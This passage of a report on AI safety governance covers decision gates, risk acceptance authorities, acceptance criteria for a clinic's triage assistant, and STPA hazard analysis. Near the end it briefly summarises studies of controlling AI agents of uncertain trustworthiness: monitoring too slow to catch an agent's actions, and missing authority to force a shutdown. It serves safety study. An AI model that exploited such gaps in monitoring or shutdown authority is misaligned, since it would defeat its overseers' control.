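Neither NIST's framework nor the AI Act prescribes a particular safety engineering method, and the draft standard allows other standards and regulations to prescribe one. Organisations can therefore choose methods that produce the evidence each decision needs. The right-hand column of the table suggests methods for each decision. For the release decision, these include a safety case and a readiness review. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A readiness review is a formal meeting to compare the evidence with the criteria and approve or refuse the release.

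| Decision | Requirement or guidance | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Start the project | NIST: written risk tolerances. *AI Risk Management Toolkit*: a risk appetite, ideally signed off by the board. CEN-CENELEC draft: objective criteria for acceptable risk | Definition of harms and hazards, the first step of STPA |
| Classify the system | AI Act, Article 6: a documented assessment before release if the provider claims that an Annex III system is not high-risk | STPA, to see whether the system can contribute to harm even when it works as specified |
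| Choose the design and control measures | AI Act, Article 9: design changes first, then other control measures, then information and training | STPA for hazards that arise between people and components; FMEA for failures of single functions |
| Release the system | AI Act, Articles 9 and 16: tests against thresholds fixed in advance, acceptable residual risk, a conformity assessment and a signed declaration | Safety case and readiness review |
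| Put the system into use | AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 27: instructions, means of override and, for some deployers, an assessment of fundamental rights | STPA of the deployer's own staffing and procedures |
| Continue, change or withdraw the system | AI Act, Article 9: evaluation of risks found through monitoring. *AI Risk Management Toolkit*: reassessment after model updates, as an option | Repeat of STPA and FMEA with data from use |

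## Choosing the decision points and who may accept a risk

Laws and standards focus on release. By then, the people who funded, designed and trained a system have already determined much of its risk, often without seeing their choices as decisions about risk. For example, a manager who signs a contract for training data limits what the model can learn, and an engineer who lets colleagues try a prototype gives the system its first users.

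### Listing the decisions an organisation already makes

An organisation can find its decision points by working backwards through the records of a recent product. Budget approvals, data contracts, reservations of computing time, access permissions and release tickets usually carry names and dates. For each one, the organisation can ask who could have refused and how hard it would have been to change course a month later. A meeting where nobody could have refused was not a decision point, however senior the attendees. Some commitments leave no record, as when a prototype spreads from team to team because people find it useful. The organisation should give these commitments a date and a named decision-maker first.

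Most AI organisations will recognise the eight decisions in the table below. Each can end in one of four ways. "Go" lets the work proceed. "Go with conditions" lets it proceed within stated limits, or requires the team to finish specified work by a set date. "Hold" keeps things as they are until better evidence arrives, and "stop" ends the plan. *NASA Program/Project Life Cycle*, a handbook chapter on how the American space agency runs its projects, calls the conditions attached to a "go" decision "liens", which the project must remove within an agreed period. Without a deadline and a consequence for missing it, such as losing permission to run the product, a team has little reason to return to unfinished safety work after a release.

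| Decision | Question | Minimum evidence | Possible outcomes | Costly to reverse afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund an idea | Could this product be acceptably safe? | A list of possible harms and the people affected; draft acceptance criteria | Go; go with money set aside for safety work; hold to consult users; stop | Jobs created and promises made to customers |
| Acquire data | May we use the data, and do they represent the people affected? | Proof of legal rights; a check of a sample for gaps and errors | Go; go without certain records; hold for a better sample; stop | Models that have already learned from the data |
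| Start a large training run | Can we test, secure and control the model we expect to get? | Results from smaller models; a test plan; security measures | Go; go with pauses for tests; hold for better security; stop | Computing costs; a model that others could steal |
| Use the system internally | Can staff use it without endangering others? | Tests of the main hazards; access limits; a way to switch it off | Go; go for a few teams; hold for more tests; stop | Data that the system has altered or leaked |
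| Release it to a limited group | Is it safe enough for a few users under close observation? | Results against the criteria; monitoring; a fallback | Go; go under supervision; hold for a retest; stop | Injuries to the first users |
| Release it fully | Does the residual risk meet every criterion at full scale? | Results from limited release; a signed acceptance of the residual risk | Go; go for some uses only; hold at limited release; stop | Customers' dependence; copies outside the company's control |
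| Make a major change | Does the earlier evidence still apply? | A description of the change; new tests of the hazards it affects | Go; go for a few users first; hold and keep the old version; stop | Data converted for the new version |
| Withdraw the system | Is it more dangerous to continue or to stop? | Incident data; a list of those who depend on the system | Withdraw now; withdraw in stages; suspend and investigate; keep it in use | Loss of a service that people relied on |

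The last column is a guide to how much evidence to demand. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can keep a copy. The same test results might therefore justify offering the model online but not publishing its weights.

Organisations easily forget to plan for withdrawing an AI system. Suppose the clinic's receptionists now sort its messages and will move to other work once the assistant takes over. If the assistant later starts missing emergencies, the director can switch it off in a minute, but nobody will be free to sort the 2,000 messages that arrive each day. When the clinic decides on full release, it should therefore also decide how long to keep receptionists ready to resume sorting.

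An organisation can skip any of the eight decisions that don't apply to it and make others together. The clinic buys its assistant, so it will never have to decide whether to start a large training run. A three-person start-up can settle both funding and data in one conversation if it records the decisions.

### Fixed stage reviews at NASA

NASA divides a space project into phases separated by key decision points. At each point, a named individual called the Decision Authority decides whether the project is ready for the next phase and sets its content, cost and schedule (NASA, 2024). NASA Goddard's *7120.5D*, a digest of an earlier version of the rules, explains that the points serve to "force a conscious decision" by management. NASA introduced them after criticism from the General Accounting Office and other independent reviewers. The current rules expire in August 2026, according to NASA's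 list of directives, so some details may have changed.

A typical project passes six points:

- **A:** the mission concept is feasible and meets a need.
- **B:** the proposed system is credible, and the project can probably build it with the available resources and at acceptable risk.
- **C:** the preliminary design meets its requirements.
- **D:** the project is ready to assemble and test the spacecraft.
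- **E:** the spacecraft and everything that supports it are ready for launch.
- **F:** the project is ready to shut the mission down safely.

Before most of these decision points, an independent Standing Review Board examines the project under strict conflict-of-interest rules. One to three months before a review, the project manager, the chair of the board and the director of the NASA centre concerned judge whether the project is ready, and they report any disagreement to the Decision Authority. This makes it harder to hold a review on the planned date when much of the evidence is missing.

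A signed Decision Memorandum records the outcome, the limits within which the project must work, any extra tasks, and how far the team may change its plans without asking again. If any signatory considers a departure from the agreed terms significant, the parties must amend the memorandum, even if the project manager considers the change minor.

An AI organisation could adopt most of this, including the single decision-maker, the independent review and the written limits. The phases fit less well because a spacecraft normally goes through design once, while a software team may release a new version every week. NASA's decision points also cover cost and schedule as much as safety, so a project can fail one for reasons unrelated to safety.

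### Event triggers

Stage reviews are planned in advance, while event triggers start a review when something happens that could make an earlier assessment wrong. NASA uses both. A project that upgrades its system between flights goes back into the life cycle and repeats the necessary reviews, and the Decision Authority can ask for a special review if, for example, a long time has passed since the last one. Suitable triggers for an AI product include a new group of users, access to a new tool, an update to the underlying model and a serious incident. The capability thresholds that developers set for general-purpose models work in a similar way.

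Triggers work only if somebody notices the event and reports it. If the clinic's assistant runs on another company's model, the clinic may learn of an update only when strange labels appear. Its contract should require the supplier to announce updates in advance. For reviews of its long-running programmes, NASA expects either the head of the responsible directorate or an independent member of the team to report that a trigger has occurred, so the report does not depend on the programme's own manager.

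### Automated checks in a release pipeline

Many software teams use a release pipeline, a chain of programs that tests each change and releases it if it passes. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes placing three gates at each of four stages (data, training, deployment and monitoring). The metric gate compares measurements, such as differences in how a model treats two groups, with thresholds. The governance gate checks legal rights, documents and human approvals. The eco gate compares energy, carbon and water use with a budget.

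Each gate returns "pass", "block" or "throttle" (restrict use). A blocked version cannot move to the next stage. The gate also stores a signed record of the measured value, the threshold and the result. In one of Catapang's scenarios, a newly trained model produces more toxic text than the threshold allows. The pipeline blocks it and reverts to the last version that passed, and the safety lead must sign off the correction and the new test results.

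An example in the paper shows how exact such rules must be. A customer service model recommends refunds for 65 per cent of one group and 55 per cent of another, a difference of 0.10. The rule flags differences greater than 0.1. Catapang writes that the rule would flag this result, but 0.10 is not greater than 0.1, so a program that followed the rule literally would let the model pass.

Catapang has not yet tested the proposal, but the paper sets out how researchers could measure the proportion of safe systems that the gates block and the proportion of dangerous ones that they let through. Catapang also concedes that a company could choose thresholds so lenient that they block nothing. Automated gates are also limited to checking what somebody thought to measure. A gate could confirm that the clinic's assistant misses very few urgent messages while the nurses are falling twelve hours behind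 with the urgent queue.

Pipeline checks therefore suit frequent changes to the software, and triggers suit changes in how and where people use it. For commitments that are hard to undo, such as a first public release, an organisation still needs a stage review in which people look at the whole system.

### Whether gates slow development

Developers who frequently release small changes may object that gates belong in industries where one project, such as a spacecraft, takes ten years. The objection is fair for any procedure that treats all changes alike, because reviews take time and a gate that wrongly blocks a good version keeps an improvement from users, perhaps even a safety improvement.

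However, scrutiny can scale with risk. NASA places projects in three categories. Category 1 covers projects that cost more than $2 billion over their lifetime, carry people or contain significant radioactive material, and the agency's associate administrator normally decides on them. Category 3 covers projects that cost less than $365 million and do not have high priority, and NASA may let the director of one of its centres decide on these. An AI company could similarly approve a change to a button's colour on automated tests alone, have a safety engineer examine a retrained model, and hold a full review only when the product gains new abilities or new users.

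A written decision can also let the team make certain changes freely. The clinic's director might let the supplier adjust the style of the draft replies at any time, but not the rule for what counts as urgent. The total amount of change needs a limit too, because twenty harmless changes can add up to a product that nobody has assessed.

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, go further and argue that good testing speeds teams up because developers can treat each modification as an experiment and keep what works. Otherwise, they depend on users' complaints and long manual checks, and may become afraid to change anything. The argument draws on Anthropic's experience and practitioners' views, and the paper includes no measurements of speed. The argument is convincing for automated tests, but much less so for reviews by a committee that meets once a month.

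### Matching the accepting authority to the risk

An organisation can also require a more senior person to decide when the risk is greater. The best-known scheme comes from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety. It combines the severity and probability of a possible accident to rate the risk as high, serious, medium or low. In the matrix on slides from the NDIA, an American defence industry association, an accident of the worst severity with a "remote" probability is a serious risk.

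The standard leaves the choice of who may accept a risk to Department of Defense instructions. *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) names these authorities, and organisations within the armed forces may adapt the scheme, as the Air Force (2026) did in its rules for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre. The last column of the table gives a possible equivalent for the clinic.

| Risk level in MIL-STD-882E | Department of Defense | Arnold test centre | Clinic |
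|---|---|---|---|
| High | Acquisition executive of the service or the department | Commander of the centre | Board |
| Serious | Program executive officer or equivalent | Head of a group or division | Director |
| Medium | Program manager | Head of a squadron | Head of nursing |
| Low | Program manager | Head of a squadron | Project manager |

Senior people can postpone a launch or pay for a redesign, which a project manager often can't, even if they understand the hazard no better than the engineers do. It is also harder for them to claim later that they weren't told about it.

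The authority must accept a risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. If the risk is serious or high, a representative of the users must formally agree first. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, explains that an acceptance is valid only for a particular configuration and environment. Gill adds that before a system enters service, the authority accepts the risk at its current level, not the level the engineers hope to reach. AcqNotes' *Element 7 accept risk and document* reproduces the passage of the standard on later changes. If accident reports or users' comments show that the risk is higher or lower than expected, the authority must accept the revised risk.

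The current edition is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is revision E with Change 1. The Arnold rules of May 2026 still refer to it. A working group identified 62 gaps in the standard, and slides from 2024 on the NDIA site outline a revision F, subject to approval.

Local adaptations can make the scheme weaker or stricter. At Arnold, the commander can accept a high risk without consulting anyone outside the centre, although two higher safety offices must be notified within five working days. Arnold is stricter about software, for which it treats serious risks as high. The centre reviews high risks every year, medium risks every two years and low risks every three, and it reviews all of them when someone modifies the system.

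Under this scheme, a manager may also be tempted to rate a risk medium to avoid taking it to the board. Someone outside the project should therefore confirm the rating before anybody accepts the risk.

### Owners, advisers and auditors

The manager whose product creates a risk owns that risk and has to keep it within limits. Advisers, such as safety engineers, lawyers and clinicians, look for hazards and challenge the owner's conclusions. Auditors check afterwards whether everyone followed the rules, and report to somebody other than the owner. Companies often call this arrangement the "three lines" model. It works badly if the roles overlap, because an auditor who helped to choose a control will be reluctant to conclude that it did not work.

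Owning a risk does not entitle a manager to accept it. The project manager at the clinic owns the risk of missed emergencies and must reduce it, but the board decides whether the clinic can accept the remaining risk.

At NASA, the project manager stays responsible for safety but works alongside specialists called Technical Authorities, who cover engineering, safety, and health and medicine. Their funding comes from outside the project, and the managers of their own centre sign their performance appraisals. They also sit on the project's control boards and take part in its daily work. In 2022, practitioners described ethicists outside the product teams as independent but having little influence on the engineers. NASA's arrangement deals with this difficulty.

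For certain programmes, the Department of Defense also has a team of experts assess the technical risks. The team should be independent of the programme office and its chain of command, and it aims to finish at least 30 days before a major decision, which leaves some time to act on any problems it finds.

Auditors and senior managers also need a record of the risks others have accepted. The Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023) requires one of its centres to maintain a database of the safety risks that senior officials have accepted, and higher safety offices can inspect it. In the NIST draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, Witte (2026) recommends using risk registers to bring risks from individual systems to the attention of senior leaders.

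### Safety vetoes

The employees who warned OpenAI's executives about security could only advise them. If a safety officer has a veto, managers under pressure to launch can't go ahead with a release until the officer agrees.

Vetoes have drawbacks too. An officer who is blamed for accidents but not for delays has a reason to refuse too often, and patients may be worse off if the clinic keeps a slow or error-prone manual system for another year. Product managers may stop looking for hazards if they regard safety as the officer's job. The officer also works for the organisation that wants to launch, and one person is easier to pressure than a department.

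Under NASA's rules, the responsible Technical Authorities must formally agree, on the technical merits, to a decision that involves residual safety risk. The people who would bear a risk to human safety, such as astronauts, or their official representatives must consent to it, and the responsible manager must formally accept it. If a Technical Authority and the manager cannot agree, they take the dispute to successively higher levels, up to the head of the agency, so a refusal does not by itself end the project. Other team members can raise a Formal Dissent, which goes to at least two levels of management above the original decision.

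While the dispute continues, the project manager may "proceed at risk" if this seems best for the project, provided that the next level of management knows. That may be tolerable during design, but at the clinic it could mean using the assistant on patients while managers argue about whether it is safe. The Department of Defense's rule that risks must be accepted before exposure would prevent this. Under that rule, the clinic's team could keep building and testing the assistant during a dispute, but could not let it affect anyone's care. Patients also cannot consent as astronauts do, since someone with chest pain will not study a risk analysis before writing to the clinic. A patients' representative could speak for them, though this is a weaker safeguard.

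A reorganisation can weaken such checks. Under the 2024 rules, NASA's associate administrator decides on the largest projects, while the chief engineer leads the engineering check on them. *NASA overhauls structure to accelerate mission delivery* (Kuper, 2026) describes a restructuring that the agency announced on 22 May. ExecutiveGov reports that under the new structure the associate administrator also serves as chief engineer. Unless NASA has separated the duties in some other way, the person who approves these projects now also leads the engineers who check them. The 2024 rules give safety and medicine their own chiefs, so part of the check would remain.

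For harms as severe as death or serious injury, the best choice is probably a veto that a named superior can override only by giving written reasons. The superior's pay should not depend on the launch date. For minor harms, advice without a veto is enough. This recommendation is based on the practice of two American agencies, not on a comparison of AI companies with and without vetoes.

### Ways of setting acceptance criteria

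An accepting authority needs a standard to compare the residual risk with. El Filali and Bedar observe that a risk limit is only symbolic without tests, and that test results mean little without a view of what is acceptable. The EU AI Act requires thresholds for high-risk systems but lets providers set the figures. Organisations can borrow three approaches from other industries.

**Fixed numerical limits.** *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) reports that operators of American nuclear plants must show that the risk of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per year of operation, and that the risk of a large radioactive release is below one in a million. Such limits are clear and hard to reinterpret after a bad result, but they still allow some risk. If 100 reactors each just met the limit for core damage, one would suffer it every 100 years on average. Nobody can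 confirm such a small probability by waiting for accidents, so operators must calculate it from models of the plant.

Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numbers and requires operators to make each risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Operators must reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the safety gained, and justify this in a safety case. The approach suits new technology, for which nobody yet knows the right number. But it needs a competent judge, because the regulator has to consider every plant individually. An AI company that applies ALARP to itself also decides which safety measures are too expensive.

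One principle for accepting risk is that a new system must be **no worse than the present service**. Railway engineers call this GAMAB, a French abbreviation meaning "globally at least as good". It is easy to explain and prevents people from rejecting a useful system because it is imperfect. However, the organisation must first measure how well the present service works, which it may never have done. The principle also allows a poor service to be replaced by an equally poor one.

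Behrens and Özcan also point out that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that they stay within that limit. AI developers mostly set their own limits. A company's board can at least take the choice of limit away from the project team, as the British toolkit recommends for public bodies.

The clinic can combine the approaches. Suppose its receptionists label 2 in 100 urgent messages as routine. The assistant should do no worse, so 2 in 100 is the upper limit. The board then chooses a stricter fixed limit of fewer than 1 in 100, because receptionists who are unsure can phone the patient and the assistant cannot. ALARP applies below the stricter limit. The rule that sends every message containing "chest pain" to the urgent queue takes a day to write, so the clinic should add it even if the assistant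 already meets that limit.

An average can hide harm to a minority. Suppose 1 in 10 urgent messages is in Polish, and the assistant misses 1 in 25 of those but only 1 in 1,000 of the others. Overall it misses about 1 in 200, well within the limit, yet the Polish-speaking patients were safer with the receptionists. The clinic therefore needs a criterion for each language as well as an overall one.

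### A gate plan for the clinic

The clinic's board approves the following plan before anyone sees a test result. The main criterion is that the assistant labels fewer than 1 in 100 urgent messages as routine. A nurse who has not seen the assistant's label judges whether each message is urgent, and a doctor settles doubtful cases.

| Decision | Evidence required | Who decides | If the evidence falls short |
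|---|---|---|---|
| Start the project | List of hazards; the receptionists' measured error rate; criteria approved by the board | Director | Stop: sign no contract |
| Obtain past messages for testing | Legal permission; messages in every language the patients use | Director, on the data protection officer's advice | Hold: widen the sample |
| Begin a silent trial of four weeks, in which nobody acts on the labels | Supplier's test results; secure handling of messages | Head of nursing | Hold: ask the supplier for better tests |
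| Begin limited use on weekday mornings, while receptionists still sort every message too | At most five missed urgent messages in the silent trial; no language with a higher error rate than the receptionists'; agreement of the safety nurse | Director | Hold: retrain the assistant and repeat the trial |
| Begin full use | Three months of limited use in which the error rate stayed within the criterion and no message in the urgent queue lay unread for more than 30 minutes; agreement of the safety nurse | Board | Hold: continue limited use |
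| Change the assistant | New silent trial if the change could affect the labels; automated tests if it affects only the style of replies | Director for labels; project manager for style | Hold: keep the old version |
| Suspend or withdraw the assistant | A serious injury, or signs that the error rate has passed the limit | Safety nurse suspends at once; director decides within a day whether to resume | Not applicable: suspension needs no proof |

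The limit of five missed messages keeps the chance of passing an assistant that misses 1 in 100 urgent messages below the 5 per cent that the board is willing to tolerate. The clinic receives about 1,120 urgent messages in four weeks, so such an assistant would miss about 11 on average and would have only about a 3 per cent chance of missing five or fewer. If the clinic allowed six, this chance would rise to about 7 per cent. However, an assistant that misses 1 in 200, which comfortably meets the criterion, would pass the trial only about half the time. A longer trial would distinguish better between the two assistants but would delay the start.

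If the safety nurse refuses to agree to limited or full use, only the board can overrule the refusal, and it must record its reasons. The receptionists remain available for the first year of full use so that they can sort the messages if use is suspended.

Even an assistant that meets the criterion will miss some urgent messages, so the plan also requires nurses to check the routine queue every two hours. If they are too busy to do so, the project manager must report this to the director, which triggers a new review.

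## Analysing hazards with a model of control (STPA)

The clinic's plan relies on the project manager to tell the director when nurses are too busy to check the routine queue, but it gives the project manager no way of finding out. The checks could lapse during a busy week without the director hearing of it, even if the software worked and nobody ignored a warning. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such gaps before they lead to injuries.

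Older methods of safety analysis, such as FMEA, treat an accident as a chain of events that begins when a part breaks or a person makes a mistake. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recount in *From Silos to Systems* (2024) that this approach proved inadequate once software made systems more complex. In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson proposed the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a matter of control. In this model, people, machines and organisations constrain one another's behaviour, and an accident happens when those constraints are missing or too weak. An accident can therefore result from a broken part or from the interaction of two parts that both work as specified. Leveson and John Thomas built STPA on this model and published a handbook for it in 2018.

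Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) summarise Leveson's insight more strongly in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, writing that most accidents in complex systems with a lot of software begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component. They give no figures for "most", but STPA would be worth using even if such accidents were a minority, because a search for broken parts is likely to miss them.

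STPA is a worst-case method, as *RL-STPA* (2026) points out. Analysts ask whether a dangerous situation can arise and do not estimate how often it will. According to Kroll and colleagues, Leveson holds that these probabilities cannot be known. That seems too pessimistic for the clinic, which can count missed messages. It still needs its silent trial to count them, because STPA gives no error rates.

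### Losses and hazards

The analysis has four steps, which analysts repeat as the system changes. They begin by identifying the losses that stakeholders could not accept, such as loss of life, money, privacy or reputation. They then draw a system boundary around the parts that designers or operators can influence, and list the hazards that could arise inside it. Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), a guideline by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon that adapts STPA to AI, recommends four to six losses, never more than ten, and two to six hazards to start with.

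For brevity, the clinic's example covers only one loss: a patient dies or suffers lasting injury because care came too late. Two hazards could lead to it.

- **Hazard A:** an urgent message lies unread for longer than the patient can safely wait.
- **Hazard B:** a patient who needs urgent care receives a reply that suggests waiting.

Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition that the system must always meet. For hazard A, the constraint could be that a nurse reads every urgent message within 30 minutes.

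Whoever chooses the losses largely determines what the analysis can find. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists six losses, all of which fall on the AI company, such as stolen intellectual property, fines and a damaged reputation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) also defines its six losses from the developer's point of view. Both papers acknowledge that others could suffer too, and a narrow list keeps a demonstration manageable. But a company that copied such a list into its release process would have the same problem as one that follows ISO 31000, because it could deal with every item without making the public any safer.

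Where to draw the boundary is also a matter of judgement. If the clinic draws it around the assistant alone, the queue of unread messages lies outside and the analysis will miss hazard A. If the boundary includes the ambulance service, the analysts will find hazards that nobody at the clinic can do anything about. PHASE's test is whether the designers have some control over a part, and it allows several boundaries for one product. This narrows the choice but still leaves room for judgement. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same documents would arrive at different structures and hazards.

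Kroll and colleagues also warn that an analysis is valid only within the frame its analysts chose, and that the more detailed it is, the easier it becomes to mistake a completed analysis for a safe system. Analysts can at least record what they left out and why, and they can also consult people outside the organisation. STPA normally draws on insiders such as designers, managers and operators. In the project described in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), however, participants helped to map how public bodies govern their algorithms, and safety engineers later used their contributions in a full STPA. The clinic could consult its patients, including those who gave up on messages and now phone.

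### The control structure

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller is a person, team, organisation or program that can constrain something else, called the controlled process. It does this through control actions, such as commands, rules and approvals, and receives feedback on the results. Each controller has a way of deciding (its control algorithm) and a picture of the situation (its process model). A nurse's process model might include the belief that nothing in the routine queue is dangerous.

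The controllers with the most authority go at the top of the diagram. For the clinic, the order from top to bottom is management, the supplier's developers, the assistant, the nurses and the patient. Control actions run down the diagram and feedback runs up.

| Controller | Control action | Acts on | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Approves a version of the assistant for use | Developers | Test results and incident reports |
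| Management | Assigns nurses to the two queues | Nurses | What nurses say about their workload |
| Developers | Install a version, with its threshold for "urgent" | Assistant | Labels that nurses have corrected |
| Assistant | Puts each message in the urgent or the routine queue | Nurses | None |
| Nurses | Reply, phone or call an ambulance | Patient | The patient's messages and answers |

The assistant receives no feedback on how far behind the nurses are, so it fills the urgent queue the same way whether two messages are waiting or 200.

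The program sits above the nurses in the diagram because the clinic requires them to finish the urgent queue first, so the program's label determines what they read. Rismani and colleagues faced the same question of where to place a program when they studied a warning system under development at a Dutch hospital, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. The alarm is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, and the doctors then stay at the top of the diagram. But if the hospital requires them to use the alarm, the program constrains their decisions and moves above them, even if its code hasn't changed.

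The clinic's draft replies are a borderline case. A nurse may rewrite them, but a nurse with 30 messages waiting probably won't.

A diagram of this kind suits a chain of command better than a group of colleagues. Rismani and colleagues concede that control and feedback are a poor way to describe joint decisions and social influence. PHASE lets analysts add sideways arrows for information that passes between collaborators, but the next step examines only control actions, so analysts scrutinise the sideways arrows less. Suppose the nurses have always asked one experienced receptionist about confusing messages. The receptionist controls nobody and may not appear in the diagram, yet moving this person to another job could do more damage than a bad software update. An organisation chart won't show such arrangements, so analysts will learn about them only by watching people at work or talking to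 them.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analysts ask how each control action could lead to a hazard. An unsafe control action is one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. STPA distinguishes four ways this can happen.

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example at the clinic | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The assistant does not put a message about chest pressure in the urgent queue when the nurses are too busy to check the routine one | A |
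| Giving it causes the hazard | The assistant puts routine messages in the urgent queue when the nurses are already falling behind | A |
| Giving it causes the hazard | A nurse sends a drafted reply that offers an appointment next week to a patient who needs an ambulance | B |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A nurse phones a patient with chest pressure only after answering a long run of older false alarms | A |
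| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Management moves the second nurse off the urgent queue while messages are still waiting | A |

The clinic's analysts have 20 combinations to examine, because there are five control actions and each can be unsafe in four ways. Some combinations do not apply. For example, putting a message in a queue takes an instant, so it cannot stop too soon.

A complete entry states the controller, the action, how the action is unsafe, the context and the hazard. Analysts are most likely to give too little detail about the context, which is often what makes the action dangerous. For example, a few routine messages in the urgent queue are harmless on a quiet day but dangerous when more messages arrive than the nurses can read.

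### Loss scenarios and design requirements

In the fourth step, the analysts write loss scenarios that describe why each unsafe control action might occur. The causes may lie in how the controller makes decisions, an outdated process model, missing feedback or a command that never takes effect. PHASE gives two to five as the expected number of scenarios for each unsafe control action. The analysts then write requirements that would prevent the scenarios or limit the damage.

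In the example of the assistant that floods the urgent queue, the developers set a low threshold for "urgent" because the board's main criterion concerns missed emergencies, and a low threshold keeps these rare. During a flu outbreak, 30 messages an hour reach the urgent queue, but the nurse on duty can read only 20. After three hours, 30 messages are waiting, and the next patient with chest pressure will wait an hour and a half. The alarm for messages unread after 15 minutes sounds, but only the nurse hears it, and the nurse is already working as fast as possible. This delay occurs even though the developers, the assistant and the nurse have all done what the clinic asked of them.

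The first design requirement is therefore that **the software must send the 15-minute alarm to the head of nursing, who can assign more nurses, and must notify the safety nurse of any message in the urgent queue that is still unread after 30 minutes.** The scenario also exposes a gap in the clinic's plan. Meeting the 30-minute limit is a condition for starting full use, but the board should also make exceeding it later a ground for suspending the assistant.

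Now take the message about chest pressure that lands in the routine queue. The clinic relies on the two-hourly checks to catch it. If about 1,940 routine messages arrive evenly over 24 hours, some 160 arrive between one check and the next. Even at ten seconds each, a nurse needs 27 minutes to skim them, more than a fifth of the nurse's time. Nurses are most likely to skip this work during the flu outbreak, when the urgent queue is overflowing too, so the two safeguards tend to fail together. This leads to a second requirement. **The software must record when a nurse completes a check, and must alert the project manager and the head of nursing when two hours have passed without one.**

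Both requirements are specific enough to test. They also change the control structure, so the analysts have to return to the third step and examine the new alerts. If an alert goes off every afternoon, the head of nursing will learn to ignore it. Rismani and colleagues list the same problem for the sepsis alarm.

### The organisation as a controller

An approval is a control action, so analysts can ask the same questions about decision points. Management might withhold approval while the receptionists are making more mistakes than the assistant would. It might also approve an unsafe version, approve a good one before the results are available, or leave an old approval in force for too long.

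Suppose the clinic runs its silent trial in January and limited use from February to April, and both go well. In the last week of April, the supplier replaces the language model that drafts the replies. The supplier calls this a change of style, for which the clinic's plan requires only automated tests and the project manager's consent. But the same model also produces the labels. In May the board approves full use based on results from the old model. The unsafe control action is "management approves full use when the test results come from an earlier version", and it leads to hazard A if the new model misses more emergencies.

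Everyone has followed the plan as they understood it. The board's process model is out of date because its members believe the results they see are for the product in front of them, and no feedback corrects them. The clinic can prevent this with two rules. Each approval must name the exact version that the clinic tested, and the software must run only that version. Any change to a model that produces labels must count as a change to the labels, whatever the supplier's reason for it.

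Carlucci and colleagues similarly modelled a generic AI developer that uses AI coding agents internally, reconstructing its rules from published safety frameworks, other company documents and laws. Before the STPA itself, they used a related method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), to check whether these documents specify a controller, control actions and feedback for each task. They recorded about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents named someone who may widen the use of a model, by allowing temporary deployment before an audit, but nobody who may narrow it. Four tasks had no named owner, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict a system.

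Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have such people and not disclose them. But outsiders cannot check whether an undisclosed person has any real power. On this point, the clinic's plan is better than the published frameworks because it names the safety nurse as the person who can suspend the assistant.

The STPA then identified eight hazards. One is that safeguards do not match the capabilities of the deployed model, which is much the same problem as the clinic's outdated approval. Delay is another concern in the paper. A company with full authority to stop an agent may still act too late, for instance if monitoring takes 30 minutes to flag something the agent did in one minute.

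### Studies of STPA on AI systems

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied both STPA and FMEA to text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models. The lead author then analysed three stages, spending 10 to 12 hours per method on each stage.

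| Stage | Unsafe control actions (STPA) | Failure modes (FMEA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters in a product | 16 | 14 |
| Using the product to plan a film | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The totals are equal by coincidence, and the entries differ in content. With both methods, the researchers found that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, which often originate in marginalised groups. STPA added entries about how teams deal with one another, including one in which the responsible AI team sends its filtering requirements to the product team too late. The researchers linked this delay to all three hazards at that stage: poor-quality data, harmful content and a lack of diversity. Testing the finished model might reveal the harmful content, but not the late delivery of the requirements.

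The study has clear limits. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have entered the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They describe their lists as illustrative, so the counts partly reflect when they stopped looking. They also did not follow a product to see which hazards occurred.

For PHASE, Rismani and colleagues added two medical cases and drew nine control diagrams in all. The third case reuses the counts from the text-to-image study, so it is not new evidence. The sepsis analysis produced 33 unsafe control actions: nine in data collection and processing, 12 in model development and 12 in clinical use. Doctors could have misread the model's alarms or trusted them too much even if the model had done well on an accuracy test.

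The other medical case was a program that learns how much insulin to give a person with diabetes. The analysis of the device itself found 17 unsafe control actions, and the diagram showed that the patient had no direct way to correct either the program or the pump. Both medical systems were still at the research stage, so these analyses could show what STPA finds but not whether it prevents injuries.

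Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario in which a company uses an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness for its internal research. The analysis starts from 18 hazards, four of which the paper lists, and traces four unsafe control actions to their causes. Mylius does not give the total number of unsafe control actions and did not examine a real company's system. One of the causes is that security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when research managers resist, and practitioners described a similar problem in the interviews.

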